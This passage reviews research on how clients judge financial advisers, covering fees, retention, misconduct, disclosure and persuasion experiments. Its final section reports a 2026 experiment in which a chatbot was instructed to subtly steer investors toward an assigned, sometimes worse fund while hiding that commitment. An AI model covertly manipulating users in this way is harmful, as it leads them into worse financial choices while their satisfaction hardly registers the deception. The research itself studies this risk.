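Two-thirds of advised adults in the British survey agreed that they had a good understanding of what advice costs, though this measures their confidence, which may differ from their knowledge. Among the 800 who had paid a fee, 68% thought it was good value or about right, 18% thought it was too expensive, and 11% did not know. But 85% had paid through deductions from their investments, so they never had to make a separate payment.

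US survey data give a rough idea of how well investors know what they pay. For *Investors in the United States*, Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,861 people with investments outside retirement accounts on behalf of FINRA's investor education foundation. Of these, 20% thought they paid no investment fees, and 18% did not know how much they paid. Some of the 20% may be right, because many brokerages now let customers trade shares without commission. But almost all mutual funds and exchange-traded funds deduct costs, and only 45% of people who owned them reported paying fund fees, while 41% said they paid none and 13% did not know.

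More than half of fund owners did not know about a cost that nearly all were paying. The survey covered people who invest alone as well as clients of advisers, but 69% used recommendations from a professional who advised them personally. Sending people more documents may not help much, because about half recalled receiving disclosures about their investments and only 11% said they read them in full.

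The RAND households also seem to have underestimated their costs. Of roughly 210 people who received advice from an individual adviser, 41 estimated that they spent nothing on it each year. The median estimate was $125. An adviser charging 1% would collect that much from an account of only $12,500, so many clients probably left out commissions and fund expenses they never saw.

According to InvestmentNews, the FINRA Foundation compared its 2018 and 2021 surveys and found that people who scored better on a test of investing reported lower fees, while people who rated their own knowledge higher reported higher fees. Because the fees were self-reported, part of the pattern may reflect who notices them. But in Canadian account records, which don't depend on memory, clients who claimed more financial knowledge also paid slightly more.

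### What clients think advice earns them

Vanguard, an American investment company that sells index funds and advice, has asked clients how much advice adds to their returns. ThinkAdvisor's *Are technology and digital advice a threat to human financial advisors?* (2022) describes the sample as 1,518 American investors with at least $100,000 who had a human adviser, a digital service or both.

Clients of human advisers estimated that they earned 15% a year with their adviser's help and would have earned 10% without it. Users of robo-advice, an automated service that recommends a portfolio from answers to an online questionnaire, estimated 24% with the service and 21% without it, according to *What can advisors learn from the rise of robo-advice?*, published by VSV-ASG, a Swiss association of asset managers.

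A client with $200,000 who believes an adviser adds five percentage points to annual returns expects an extra $10,000 a year. That client will regard a 1% fee, or $2,000, as a bargain. No gain close to that size appears in the account records. Even the Canadian clients who would otherwise have held much more cash came out only slightly ahead.

The estimates are probably unreliable. Vanguard ran the survey in July 2021, after American share prices had risen by about 40% in a year, and clients may have credited their advisers with part of the market's gain. They also had to guess what they would have earned alone, because no statement shows it. Vanguard still summarised the result for advisers as "Advice adds value across the board", which presents clients' beliefs as a measurement.

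In Vanguard's *Quantifying the investor's view on the value of human and robo-advice* (2022), more than 90% of clients with human advisers said they would not consider a digital service. They believed a digital service would add two points less to their returns. That belief probably contributes to their loyalty and makes it reasonable.

Clients may also have good reasons to stay that are unrelated to returns. Vanguard's *The emotional and time value of advice* counts peace of mind and the time clients save by delegating their finances as benefits of advice. But a client who is calm because they expect five extra percentage points of return a year would also report peace of mind, so a survey has to ask about expected returns too.

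### Why clients hire, keep and dismiss advisers

Morningstar, a research firm that sells software to advisers, has asked investors open-ended questions about the beginning, middle and end of their relationship with an adviser. Its staff sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several. *Navigating the Client Lifecycle in Financial Advice* (Labotka, Lamas and Murphy, 2024) reports that about a third of investors mentioned a specific need, such as planning for retirement, when asked about hiring an adviser.

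Feelings matter more once the relationship is under way. Morningstar's *Why Do Investors Keep Their Financial Advisors Around?* reports the reasons 620 clients gave for staying. The most common, at 37%, was discomfort with handling their own finances. Another 22% mentioned the quality of the advice, 16% help with making decisions and sticking to them, and 12% returns.

One client wrote, "Money makes me nervous", as the peace-of-mind theory would lead us to expect. Another client's reason fits the objection to that theory, "He makes our tiny contribution much larger with his money magic." Both clients would probably rate their advisers highly.

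Labotka and Lamas (2023), in *Why Do Investors Fire Their Financial Advisor?*, collected 184 explanations from people who had dismissed an adviser. The quality of advice came up in 32% of them, the relationship in 21%, cost in 17% and returns in 11%. Complaints about quality are not necessarily judgments of the advice itself, because the category covers any advice that the client thought was not helping them reach their goals. Labotka and Lamas found that the trouble often began when an adviser spent too little time getting to know the client.

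Advisers also lost clients by not keeping in touch. Many people who complained about communication assumed that an adviser they had not heard from was doing nothing. One former client objected to paying high fees for little advice. That complaint may have been fair, but a client could also make it about an adviser who had checked a sound portfolio and rightly left it alone. Such an adviser can reassure the client with a phone call.

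People who had dismissed an adviser had average investable assets of about $1 million, compared with $540,000 for those who had not, and scored higher on financial literacy. Similarly, 12% of British clients with household incomes of at least £100,000 said they were very unlikely to use the same adviser again, compared with 7% of all clients. Wealthier and more knowledgeable people may find it easier to recognise poor advice. They may also get more offers from rival advisers, or have had more years in which to dismiss an adviser.

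Clients' stated reasons for leaving an adviser are only a rough guide to the causes, because people explain a decision after they have made it. Morningstar's *What Clients Do After Firing Their Advisor* reports that, among clients who replaced their adviser, only one of the top five reasons for firing the old adviser was also a top-five reason for hiring the new one. Morningstar suggests that these clients may exaggerate particular frustrations in hindsight.

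### How many clients leave

Labotka and Lamas found that only 185 of the 3,003 people they surveyed, or 6%, had ever dismissed an adviser, and they called this good news for the profession. But only 484 of the 3,003 had an adviser at the time, and many of the others may never have had one. Labotka told RIA Intel's *Why Do Investors Fire Their Advisors?* that only 30% of the people who had dismissed an adviser still worked with one, which leaves about 130 who did not. Adding them to the 484 current clients gives 614 people known to have had an adviser, of whom about 30% had dismissed one. The true share is probably lower, because the 614 leaves out people who lost their only adviser for other reasons, such as the adviser retiring or the client moving away, but it is still likely to be well above 6%.

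Most people who dismiss an adviser don't hire another, so they no longer appear in surveys of advised clients. ThinkAdvisor's *Most Clients Who Fire Their Advisor Don't Get a New One* (2026) describes a later Morningstar report on 185 such people, possibly the same people as in the earlier report, since the number is identical. Of these, 73% had given up professional advice and 27% had hired someone else. Only 13% of those who gave up advice had left solely because they were comfortable handling their own finances.

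Suppose 80% of the 484 current clients, or 387 people, were satisfied. If none of the 130 who had left their adviser and not hired another had been satisfied, satisfaction among all 614 would be 63%. In this extreme case, a survey of only current clients would overstate satisfaction by 17 percentage points.

### Money that follows the broker's pay

Where clients put their money does not fully show what they value if they invest through a broker, because the choice is partly the broker's. Christoffersen, Evans and Musto (2013), in *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?*, used mutual funds' regulatory filings to measure how much each fund paid the brokers who sold it. Funds that paid brokers more attracted more money, especially when the broker did not belong to the fund company's own group, which suggests that clients were not choosing funds purely on their merits.

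When brokers kept a larger share of the charge that clients paid at purchase, the fund tended to perform worse afterwards. Revenue sharing, in which the fund company pays the broker out of its own income, did not predict poor performance. A broker paid at purchase has less to lose if a disappointed client later sells, while one whose payments depend on the money staying in the fund has some reason to care how it performs. Money flowing into a fund is therefore weak evidence that clients like it, as were the sales of dominated bonds that Egan studied.

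### Clients who follow their adviser

When an adviser changes firms, clients must decide whether to follow, so their choice is better evidence of loyalty than staying with an adviser who hasn't moved. American brokerages used to make following difficult by suing advisers who took their clients with them. Under an agreement called the Broker Protocol, member firms let departing advisers keep their client lists when they moved to another member. Reuter (2019) explained in *Discussion of "Unlocking Clients"* that the firms wanted to reduce their legal bills. They joined at different times, so researchers could compare firms that had joined with those that had not.

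Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2021) used these differences in *Unlocking clients* and found that about 40% of client assets follow advisers who change firms. The clients who went were evidently attached to the adviser rather than the firm. The other 60% is harder to interpret, because some clients may have preferred the firm and others may never have got round to the paperwork.

Such loyalty gives firms a reason to tolerate bad conduct. If an adviser manages $100 million at a yearly fee of 1%, the firm collects $1 million a year. If the firm fires the adviser and 40% of the money leaves too, it loses $400,000 a year in fees. Before the Protocol, it could threaten to sue and might have kept more of the money. Consistent with this, Gurun and colleagues found that firms became less willing to fire advisers for misconduct once clients were free to follow them.

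The freedom to follow an adviser to a new firm can still help clients. An adviser who expects to keep a client after changing employers has more reason to treat that client well, and a client who likes a good adviser can stay with them without facing a lawsuit. But clients can use this freedom to protect themselves only if they can tell which advisers are worth following.

### Advisers with a record of misconduct

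*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, usually at a less reputable firm and for less pay.

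Misconduct was concentrated at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with richer, older and less educated populations. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms specialise in clients who know little about finance, while others use a clean record to attract clients who check. This would explain how advisers with a public record of misconduct can stay in business, since their clients are the people least likely to look it up.

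Lin and colleagues found that only 20% of the investors they surveyed had ever checked a financial professional's background with a regulator, although anyone can look up an American adviser's disciplinary record online for free. Among those who frequently traded through a professional, 45% had. In Britain, the FCA found that only 35% of people who had started with their adviser within the past three years or so had compared two or more advisers. Those who hadn't most often said that somebody had recommended the adviser. Friends can say what an adviser is like to deal with, but they find it as hard as anyone else to judge the advice.

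### Leaving after somebody else's fraud

Clients sometimes leave advisers who have done nothing wrong. In December 2008, the American financier Bernard Madoff admitted to a fraud that had paid existing investors with money from new ones. The victims were concentrated in certain communities, so *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) could compare places the fraud had hit hard with places it had barely touched.

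People in the affected communities withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into bank deposits, and the advisers there were more likely to close. The effect seems to have spread through social networks, as people heard from friends and acquaintances who had lost money. Advisers who also offered services that can build trust, such as financial planning, had fewer withdrawals.

This is some of the best behavioural evidence for the peace-of-mind theory. If the theory is right, people who lose trust in their adviser will retreat to the bank, and much of this money seems to have gone there. Their departure is weak evidence about the quality of the advice they had been getting. An honest adviser with a cheap portfolio could lose clients because of Madoff, while an expensive adviser who had held regular planning meetings might keep theirs.

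### Free advice that few people wanted

If clients chose advisers mainly for the quality of the advice, good free advice should be popular. The German experiment described in the previous section tested this. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues report in the published version, *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), that a large brokerage offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. Only about 5%, or some 400 people, accepted. The customers who most needed the advice were the least likely to take it, and those who accepted hardly followed it.

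These customers were already active investors at a brokerage, and people who prefer to choose their own investments are probably less interested in advice than people who look for an adviser. Part of the explanation may also be that the offer came without the long acquaintance that clients in the RAND and Morningstar surveys valued highly. Customers needed a good deal of trust to change their portfolios on a stranger's free recommendation, because they had little way of knowing that it was unbiased.

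### Why retention is a poor measure of quality

Retention is an imperfect measure of client satisfaction, though firms often cite it as proof that clients are happy. In the FCA's survey, 56% of advised adults had been with their adviser for more than five years, up from 48% in 2017, but satisfaction had not risen. Even among clients who rated their satisfaction at 6 or lower, only 20% said they were very unlikely to use the same adviser again. Some fairly satisfied clients did not expect to return, perhaps because they needed advice only once.

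A client who weighed up the decision would leave when

S × Y > C

where S is the yearly saving they expect from leaving, Y is the number of years they expect to benefit, and C is the cost of leaving, including the effort. S depends on what the client knows, and C can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the adviser's work.

Clients who don't know what they pay or what their adviser adds can underestimate how much they would gain by leaving. A client with $200,000 who could save 1% a year by moving would gain $2,000 a year. If the client believes that the fund charges nothing, they expect to gain nothing by moving. If they also believe that the adviser adds five percentage points a year to their returns, they expect to lose $10,000 a year, and would stay even if leaving were free and effortless.

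Inertia can keep clients in place even when S is large, because many never calculate it. Two-thirds of the advised adults in the FCA's survey said they most recently received advice because their adviser had contacted them for an annual review. These clients could stay just by accepting the invitation, whereas leaving would have meant finding another adviser or managing their own money.

Exit charges make leaving more expensive, and clients give them too much weight because they are easy to see. Suppose a $100,000 annuity costs 1.5% a year more than a good alternative and has a surrender charge of 7%, which falls by one point each year. Waiting a year would save the client $1,000 on the charge but cost $1,500 in extra fees, so it would be better to leave at once. But the client would see the $7,000 charge as a single sum and would never get a bill for the extra fees.

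Taxes have a similar effect. If a client's $100,000 account includes $40,000 of untaxed gains, selling everything at a 15% tax rate creates a $6,000 tax bill. If the new portfolio grows by 6% a year and the old one would have grown by 5%, the new balance takes more than six years to catch up. But the old balance overstates what the client has, because tax is still owed on the gains. A client who would eventually sell anyway, at the same tax rate, is ahead within a year of moving. Staying can be sensible for someone who plans to leave the account to heirs, since under American rules the tax on those gains may never fall due.

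Retention rates also depend on how firms count. Samantha Lamas of Morningstar told RIA Intel that many people take money out instead of firing their adviser. A client who moves $400,000 of a $500,000 account elsewhere still counts as retained if the firm counts clients. Measuring retention by assets avoids that problem, but a rising market can then hide withdrawals. If clients take out 10% of their money and the rest grows by 15%, the firm ends the year managing 3.5% more than it started with.

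Complaint numbers are also a poor measure of satisfaction. In the FCA's survey, 23% of investors had experienced a problem with an investment, a trading platform or related advice in the previous year, but only 17% of those had complained. Of those who had not, 46% thought nothing would happen if they did. A firm with few complaints and high retention may have satisfied clients, or clients who noticed a problem but decided that neither complaining nor leaving was worth the trouble.

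## Laboratory experiments on how people judge an adviser

Surveys cannot show whether clients are satisfied because of the advice, the adviser's manner or a good year in the market. In an experiment, researchers write the advice themselves, so they know how good it is and can change one detail at a time to see what leads people to rate an adviser highly.

### Being right about easy questions

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, showed 1,274 Australians videos of two advisers, played by actors, who disagreed about four financial decisions. Only one adviser was right on each decision. Participants chose whose advice they would follow, and each correct choice earned them an entry in a draw for A$50.

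The two easy decisions were whether to use an inheritance to pay off expensive credit card debt and whether to merge several pension accounts that each charged fees. The two harder ones were whether to buy shares in many companies or in one large one, and whether to choose the index fund with the lowest fee. The adviser who was wrong about fees admitted that index funds were almost identical but recommended avoiding the cheap ones because "you get what you pay for". In a separate test, about four in ten people who heard this argument thought it was good advice.

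Participants then said which adviser was more trustworthy, competent and professional, or whether the two were equal. Some advisers had been right about both easy decisions and wrong about both hard ones. Participants rated them about as highly as advisers who had been right every time. Other advisers had been right about both hard decisions and wrong about both easy ones, and participants trusted them less than anyone except advisers who had been wrong every time. Both kinds of adviser were right twice and wrong twice, but participants preferred the ones who were right about the easy decisions, which required no advice.

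These judgments are partly reasonable. Someone who recommends ignoring credit card debt is probably a poor adviser, and a participant who cannot judge an answer about fund fees has no reason to lower an adviser's rating. The effect of order is harder to justify. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began with bad advice on an easy decision than to those who began with good advice, even when both gave equal amounts of good advice on equally difficult decisions. *First Impressions Matter* (2018), the published version of the study, also reports that people more often follow advisers who give good advice before bad.

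Good advice on an easy question usually matches what the client already thinks. Agnew and colleagues therefore think a dishonest adviser could exploit their result by agreeing with the client about something simple, then recommending something costly and complicated. Advisers in the Boston audit study did something similar when they praised a client's index funds and then suggested replacing them.

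A professional credential also helped advisers. The words "Certified Financial Planner" appeared for a few seconds beside some advisers' names. In the first choice, participants were about 5 percentage points less likely to follow an adviser without the label, whatever the quality of the advice. The credential is real and respected in Australia, so paying attention to it is sensible. But when the researchers asked 240 other people to compare 11 real and invented credentials, the invented "Master Financial Planner" and "Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation" came second and third. The main experiment did not test invented labels, but an adviser could probably gain from one.

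Participants also tended to avoid older advisers. That finding is weaker because only two actors, a man and a woman, played the older advisers, and viewers may have disliked something about them other than their age.

### How a first impression hardens

A client who cannot tell whether a piece of advice is good could ignore it when judging the adviser, or could count it in the adviser's favour. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (*Learning and Confirmation Bias*, 2018) ran a larger experiment to find out which people do, using a model from Fryer, Harms and Jackson (*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, 2017).

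Suppose a client thinks there is a probability λ that an adviser is good. Good advisers give right answers with probability s, and bad advisers give them with probability 1 − s. After a clearly right answer, the client should raise the probability to

λ′ = sλ / (sλ + (1 − s)(1 − λ))

If λ starts at 50% and s is 75%, one clearly right answer raises λ to 75%. Suppose the adviser then gives three answers that the client cannot judge. A client who ignores them stays at 75%. In Fryer and colleagues' model, a client has to interpret each answer as it arrives, and reads an unclear one as right if they already think well of the adviser. This client's λ rises to 90%, then 96%, then 99%. If the first answer had been clearly wrong, the same three unclear answers would have lowered λ from 25% to 1%. Two clients who hear the same advice on three subjects can therefore end up almost certain of opposite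 conclusions.

The larger experiment had 2,003 participants and used the same four decisions, but every adviser was right twice and wrong twice. Participants chose the right advice 88% of the time on credit card debt and 64% of the time on index fund fees. From the pattern of choices, the researchers estimated that 63% of participants read unclear advice as confirming what they already thought of the adviser. Impulsive people were more likely to do so. Participants preferred certified advisers by 5 percentage points when advice was hard to judge and by 2.6 points when it was easy.

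The 63% is inferred from a model rather than observed directly. The model assumes that people either ignore unclear advice completely or count it fully, though the researchers accept that many may fall in between. They also had to assume a value for s, but changing it from 75% to 60% made little difference.

The experiment also estimated how much more participants would pay for an adviser who started well. Participants said whether they would pay a set fee, between $50 and $750, for an hour with either adviser. In an example based on the researchers' estimates, a client who has just heard one adviser get an easy question right would pay $176 more for that adviser than for the rival. After three more answers that the client cannot judge, the premium is still $176 if the client ignores them but $214 if the client does not. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the amounts, because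 the margin of error for the estimated premium for a preferred adviser runs from $189 to $4,639.

### Advice that contradicts the client

Unlike these experiments, *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar and Sun, 2025) measured what clients believed beforehand about how to invest. In Boston-area laboratories in 2012, about 500 people ranked seven parts of an investment strategy by importance. Each person's ranking gave a score from −4 (most in favour of picking shares and timing the market) to +4 (most in favour of diversification and low fees).

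Each person then watched a video of an actor giving four to six minutes of advice, which the researchers had written with help from working advisers. One version recommended cheap index funds, and the other recommended actively managed funds with good records. The researchers assigned the videos at random, so about half the participants heard advice that contradicted their beliefs.

On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated advice that contradicted their beliefs 0.64 points lower than advice that matched them, more than a third of a standard deviation. They also rated advice to buy index funds 0.64 points higher than advice to buy active funds, so the quality of the advice affected ratings about as much as its agreement with their beliefs. Participants were rating whether they agreed with the recommendation, which made some penalty for contradiction almost inevitable. But their ratings of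 how convincing they found the advice followed a similar pattern.

People changed their minds anyway, and those who knew less about finance did so whichever video they saw.

| | Six or more of eight finance questions right | Five or fewer right |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in rating when advice contradicted beliefs | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Average shift towards index funds among people who had favoured active investing and saw the index fund video | 2.8 points | 3.3 points |
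| Average shift towards active investing among people who had favoured index funds and saw the active fund video | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |

The less knowledgeable group rated bad advice only 0.2 points lower than good advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their ratings therefore gave almost no indication of the advice's quality, yet both videos changed their beliefs a great deal. The more knowledgeable group's ratings reflected quality to some extent, mainly because members who already favoured index funds disliked the active video.

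Participants also chose which of six portfolios they would receive if they won a $3,000 prize. Among those who had favoured active investing, 81% chose an index fund after hearing the case for index funds, compared with 25% after hearing the case for active funds. Each index fund had an active counterpart with about the same risk and past return after fees, so participants were not simply choosing the fund with the better figures. Some may still have been trying to please the researchers, or may have trusted a video more because they saw it at a famous university.

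In this experiment, people who favoured active investing rated the index fund video only about a quarter of a point below the active one, a difference that could be due to chance, and most of them then chose an index fund. This weakens the excuse that advisers cater to clients' views because clients reject advice they do not want to hear. Schoar and Sun conclude that advisers have more freedom to correct their clients than this excuse implies, especially clients who know little. Because those clients are open to advice, they are also exposed to bad advice.

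Participants also said how likely they would be to return to the adviser with their own money. Those who already favoured index funds and heard advice that agreed with them were no keener to return than fans of active investing who heard their own views. Schoar and Sun infer that recommending index funds is unlikely to be profitable for advisers. Participants did not like the adviser less when the advice contradicted their views, so asking only about likability would not have revealed the disagreement.

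### Advisers who resemble their clients

Real advisers, unlike actors following a script, might give better advice to some clients than to others. Stolper and Walter (2019), in *Birds of a Feather*, studied whether clients are more likely to follow advisers who resemble them, using records of nearly 2,400 meetings at a German savings bank where conditions were close to those of a laboratory. The bank assigned clients to advisers more or less at random within three bands of wealth, gave advisers standard portfolios to recommend and paid them no commissions.

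One study compared clients and advisers on four characteristics: sex, age, marital status and whether they had children at home. The clients most like their advisers were 8.8 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than those least like them. The average likelihood was about 73%. Men followed advice more often when the adviser was a man or close to them in age. Women followed it more often when they shared the adviser's marital or parental status.

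Stolper and Walter looked at recommendations to new clients to check whether clients who resembled their adviser had received better advice. The types of investment, the fees and the independent ratings of the funds were much the same regardless of similarity. Similarity had no effect on clients who worked in finance, who could judge the advice for themselves.

Following advice is not the same as being satisfied with it, and the researchers found no sign that similarity brought clients back for another meeting, although there were few repeat meetings in the data. The result shows that clients' decisions depended on something unrelated to quality. That might have been harmless or even useful at this bank, which paid no commissions, but a firm that depends on commissions could sell poor products by matching clients with advisers like themselves.

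### When advisers disclose a conflict

Regulators often respond to conflicted advice by requiring disclosure, on the theory that clients who know about a commission will allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. One participant guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from a second participant who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses learned of this.

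Advisers who gained from high guesses inflated their advice, and they inflated it more when the guesser knew about this incentive. An adviser who expects the guesser to discount the advice has a reason to start higher. Disclosure can also make advisers feel less guilty, since the guesser has been warned. Guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. For example, if the coins are worth $16, an adviser might say $20 without disclosure, and the guesser might take off $2 and end up $2 too high. With disclosure, the adviser might say $24, and the guesser might take off $5 and end up $3 too high. In the experiment, disclosure left guessers with less money on average and advisers with more.

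*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes a second problem with disclosure. Participants chose between two prize draws after an adviser had recommended the worse one. When the adviser disclosed that they would gain if the participant followed the recommendation, participants trusted it less but were more likely to follow it. Once both people know about the conflict, refusing the advice looks like accusing the adviser of corruption and denies them a reward they have in effect just asked for. The pressure eased when somebody else made the disclosure, when participants could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. Counting only how many people took the advice would therefore have overstated their trust in it.

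Other experiments on disclosure are less discouraging. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found the result stated in the title. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice, and neither do employees whose firms set their pay. Agents in the Indian insurance audit could also avoid disclosure by selling products that the rule did not cover.

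Schoar and Sun also tested disclosure by having some of their actors say they earned a flat fee and others say they earned commission. Participants rated the advice 0.55 points higher on the 9-point scale when it came from a flat-fee adviser. On average, the videos shifted beliefs towards the recommendation by 1.37 points when the adviser said nothing about pay, about 1.7 points when the adviser mentioned a flat fee and 0.94 points when the adviser mentioned commission. People who knew less about finance reacted more strongly to the adviser's pay, an incentive they understood even though they could not judge the argument.

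The results probably differ from those of the coin and prize-draw experiments because the advice was recorded. An actor with a fixed script could not exaggerate after disclosing a commission, and viewers could reject the advice without offending anyone. Even under these favourable conditions, disclosure did not help people tell good advice from bad. A commission made them discount the case for index funds as well as active ones.

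### Strangers, small stakes and long relationships

Participants in these experiments risked very little. Those in Australia earned about A$4 and a few entries in a prize draw, and might have thought harder about advice on their own retirement savings. But thinking harder helps only people who can tell good advice from bad. Clients in ASIC's 2012 test had their own retirement money at stake, and most of those who received poor advice still thought it was good.

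The Australian participants also saw two advisers side by side, which most real clients never do, so ratings outside the laboratory are probably less closely related to quality than ratings in these experiments.

The evidence on how long first impressions last is less clear. According to the University of Florida (2026), a review that pooled studies of first impressions at work found that their influence weakens over time but does not disappear. In the German bank's records, resemblance to the adviser also mattered less to long-standing customers. Clients who know their adviser well have other evidence, such as whether the adviser returns calls and remembers what they agreed.

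But very little of that evidence concerns the quality of the advice, and market returns are too erratic to reveal it. If most clients read unclear evidence as confirming what they already think, ten years of it could strengthen a good first impression. No experiment has run long enough to test this, and Schoar and Sun say their results apply least to advice that depends on a personal relationship.

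The pressure that Sah and colleagues found is likely to be stronger when a client knows the adviser well. Their participants were reluctant to offend someone they had just met. A client who has known an adviser for fifteen years, and perhaps recommended them to relatives, has more to lose by questioning a commission.

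## Experiments in which people take advice from a chatbot

A chatbot answers each person individually, as a real adviser would, whereas an actor in a recorded video gives every viewer the same advice and cannot answer questions. Researchers can still decide what the chatbot recommends by changing its instructions, so they can keep its manner the same, switch the recommendation from a good product to a bad one, and see whether people notice.

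Chatbots are AI assistants that reply in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 private investors in Britain by the polling firm Opinium. In the survey, 54% had used AI to get information about investing, and 43% would use it when deciding where to invest.

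### Two funds that track the same index

Greubel and colleagues, economists at the University of Bayreuth in Germany, ran an online experiment with 3,700 participants in April and May 2026. In it, 2,300 participants played investors and 800 played human advisers. The other 600 represented banks. They made no decisions but earned a bonus if an investor chose the fund their bank's chatbot promoted.

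Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds. At the start, they decided how many units to put into an index fund every round, with a minimum of 15. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each round, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

Investors then chose between two funds that tracked this index. Fund A took 2 units from every contribution and 9% of the final balance. Fund B took 6 units from every contribution and 3% of the final balance. For someone who contributes x units a round, the final balances are

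Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

where G is the growth of the index over the six rounds, which is the same for both funds. Leaving growth aside, a contribution of 100 units keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units with fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with fund B. A contribution of 40 units keeps 34.6 with fund A and 33.0 with fund B. The funds are equally good when 0.91x − 1.82 = 0.97x − 5.82, which gives x = 66.7.

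Fund A was therefore better for smaller contributions and fund B for larger ones, whatever the index did. For each investor, one fund was the right choice and the other was dominated. Investors saw the exact fees only after they had fixed their contributions, so advice could affect only their choice of fund.

### How far the advice moved people

Of 300 investors who chose between two funds without advice, 64% picked the better one. Another 600 could consult a chatbot described only as an AI adviser, and 600 could consult the same chatbot described as their bank's. Another 600 got advice from an ordinary participant, and 200 from a participant who worked as a financial adviser. Each adviser promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random.

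The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The researchers instructed it to answer in at most three short sentences, subtly steer undecided investors towards its assigned fund, and never reveal that it was committed to one. They gave it no arguments to use. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time, so its bad recommendations came from its instructions, not confusion about the fees. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose their fund, the same as the fixed payment for taking part.

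| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% | 53 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% | 55 points |
| Professional advisers | 82% | 38% | 44 points |
| Ordinary participants | 80% | 49% | 31 points |

Both chatbots moved people further than ordinary participants did, whether toward the better fund or the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 professionals took part. The chatbots led them by 6 points when promoting the better fund, a borderline result, and by 4 points when promoting the worse one, which could be chance.

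The groups also took part on different days, so investors were not randomly assigned to a kind of adviser. For example, Europeans made up 54% of the investors advised by ordinary participants but only 37% of those without advice. Allowing for such differences barely changed the results. The comparison between good and bad advice from the same kind of adviser is more reliable, because whether an investor got good or bad advice was random.

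Without advice, 64% of investors chose well, but the rate differed sharply by contribution. Of those who contributed 67 units or more, for whom fund B was better, 88% chose correctly, compared with 28% of those who contributed less. These figures imply that about four in five investors without advice chose fund B, whether or not it was better for them. Many probably looked for the lower percentage charge. That is a sensible way to compare ordinary funds by their expense ratios, but it fails here for small contributions.

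Good advice helped most when this rule was misleading. Among people who contributed less, the neutral chatbot raised correct choices from 28% to 74%, and the bank's chatbot raised them to 86%. Bad advice from either chatbot cut correct choices among the larger contributors from 88% to about 48%. The University of Bayreuth's press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) presents this drop as evidence that AI advice can lead financially capable people away from good decisions. The larger contributors did score higher on financial literacy, but some of them may have chosen correctly only because the rule happened to give the right answer for them.

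The researchers also compared transcripts to find out why the chatbot was more persuasive than people. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbot as to a human, usually just one. The chatbot and the human advisers made clear recommendations about equally often, but the chatbot used fees as an argument more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 81%).

The chatbot and the human advisers differed more in how persuasive they sounded. The researchers had GPT-5 mini score this from 1 to 9, and the chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for this score cut the chatbot's lead in winning investors over from 12 points to 2, but the lead was 6 points when the researchers also adjusted for writing style. The chatbot may argue better. However, GPT-5 mini had partly written the conversations it scored. Another company's model gave similar results, but both models could be biased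 towards the way chatbots write.

### Ratings that barely registered the harm

Investors rated their satisfaction with the advice from 1 to 5. The neutral chatbot averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, a gap too large to be chance. The bank's chatbot averaged 3.98 and 3.76. Switching from good advice to bad reduced correct choices by 53 percentage points but lowered the satisfaction rating by only a third of a point, and the rating stayed well above the middle of the scale.

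One person's rating is therefore weak evidence of whether the advice was good. If individual ratings typically fall about one point either side of the average, someone who got the good advice would give a higher rating than someone who got the bad advice only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A firm with hundreds of ratings of both versions could detect the difference, but a firm that had only the bad version would see an average of 3.75 and have little reason to worry. This limits the usefulness of the researchers' suggestion that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit.

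A firm that chose between these advisers by client satisfaction could have picked the more harmful one. Investors gave the ordinary participants who advised them an average satisfaction rating of 3.55 across good and bad advice, which was lower than the rating for the chatbot that promoted the worse fund. But about 65% of the investors advised by ordinary participants chose correctly, compared with 34% of those advised by that chatbot.

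But the stakes were very small. One unit contributed in every round grows to about 11 units on average, so an investor who contributed 100 units a round and chose the wrong fund lost about 22 units, or 6 pence. Even for the smallest contributions, the expected loss was less than 9 pence. People might check advice about their own savings more carefully and be angrier to find it was wrong, although most of the clients in ASIC's study approved of poor advice even with more at stake.

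### Sponsored recommendations and disclosure

The researchers also tested disclosure by telling investors who used the bank's chatbot that the participant representing the bank would get a bonus that depended on which fund the investors chose. This had no detectable effect on the chatbot's influence, but the margin of error for bad advice is about 8 percentage points either way, so a modest benefit is possible. Investors did not know which fund would earn the bonus, so they could not tell in which direction to correct the advice.

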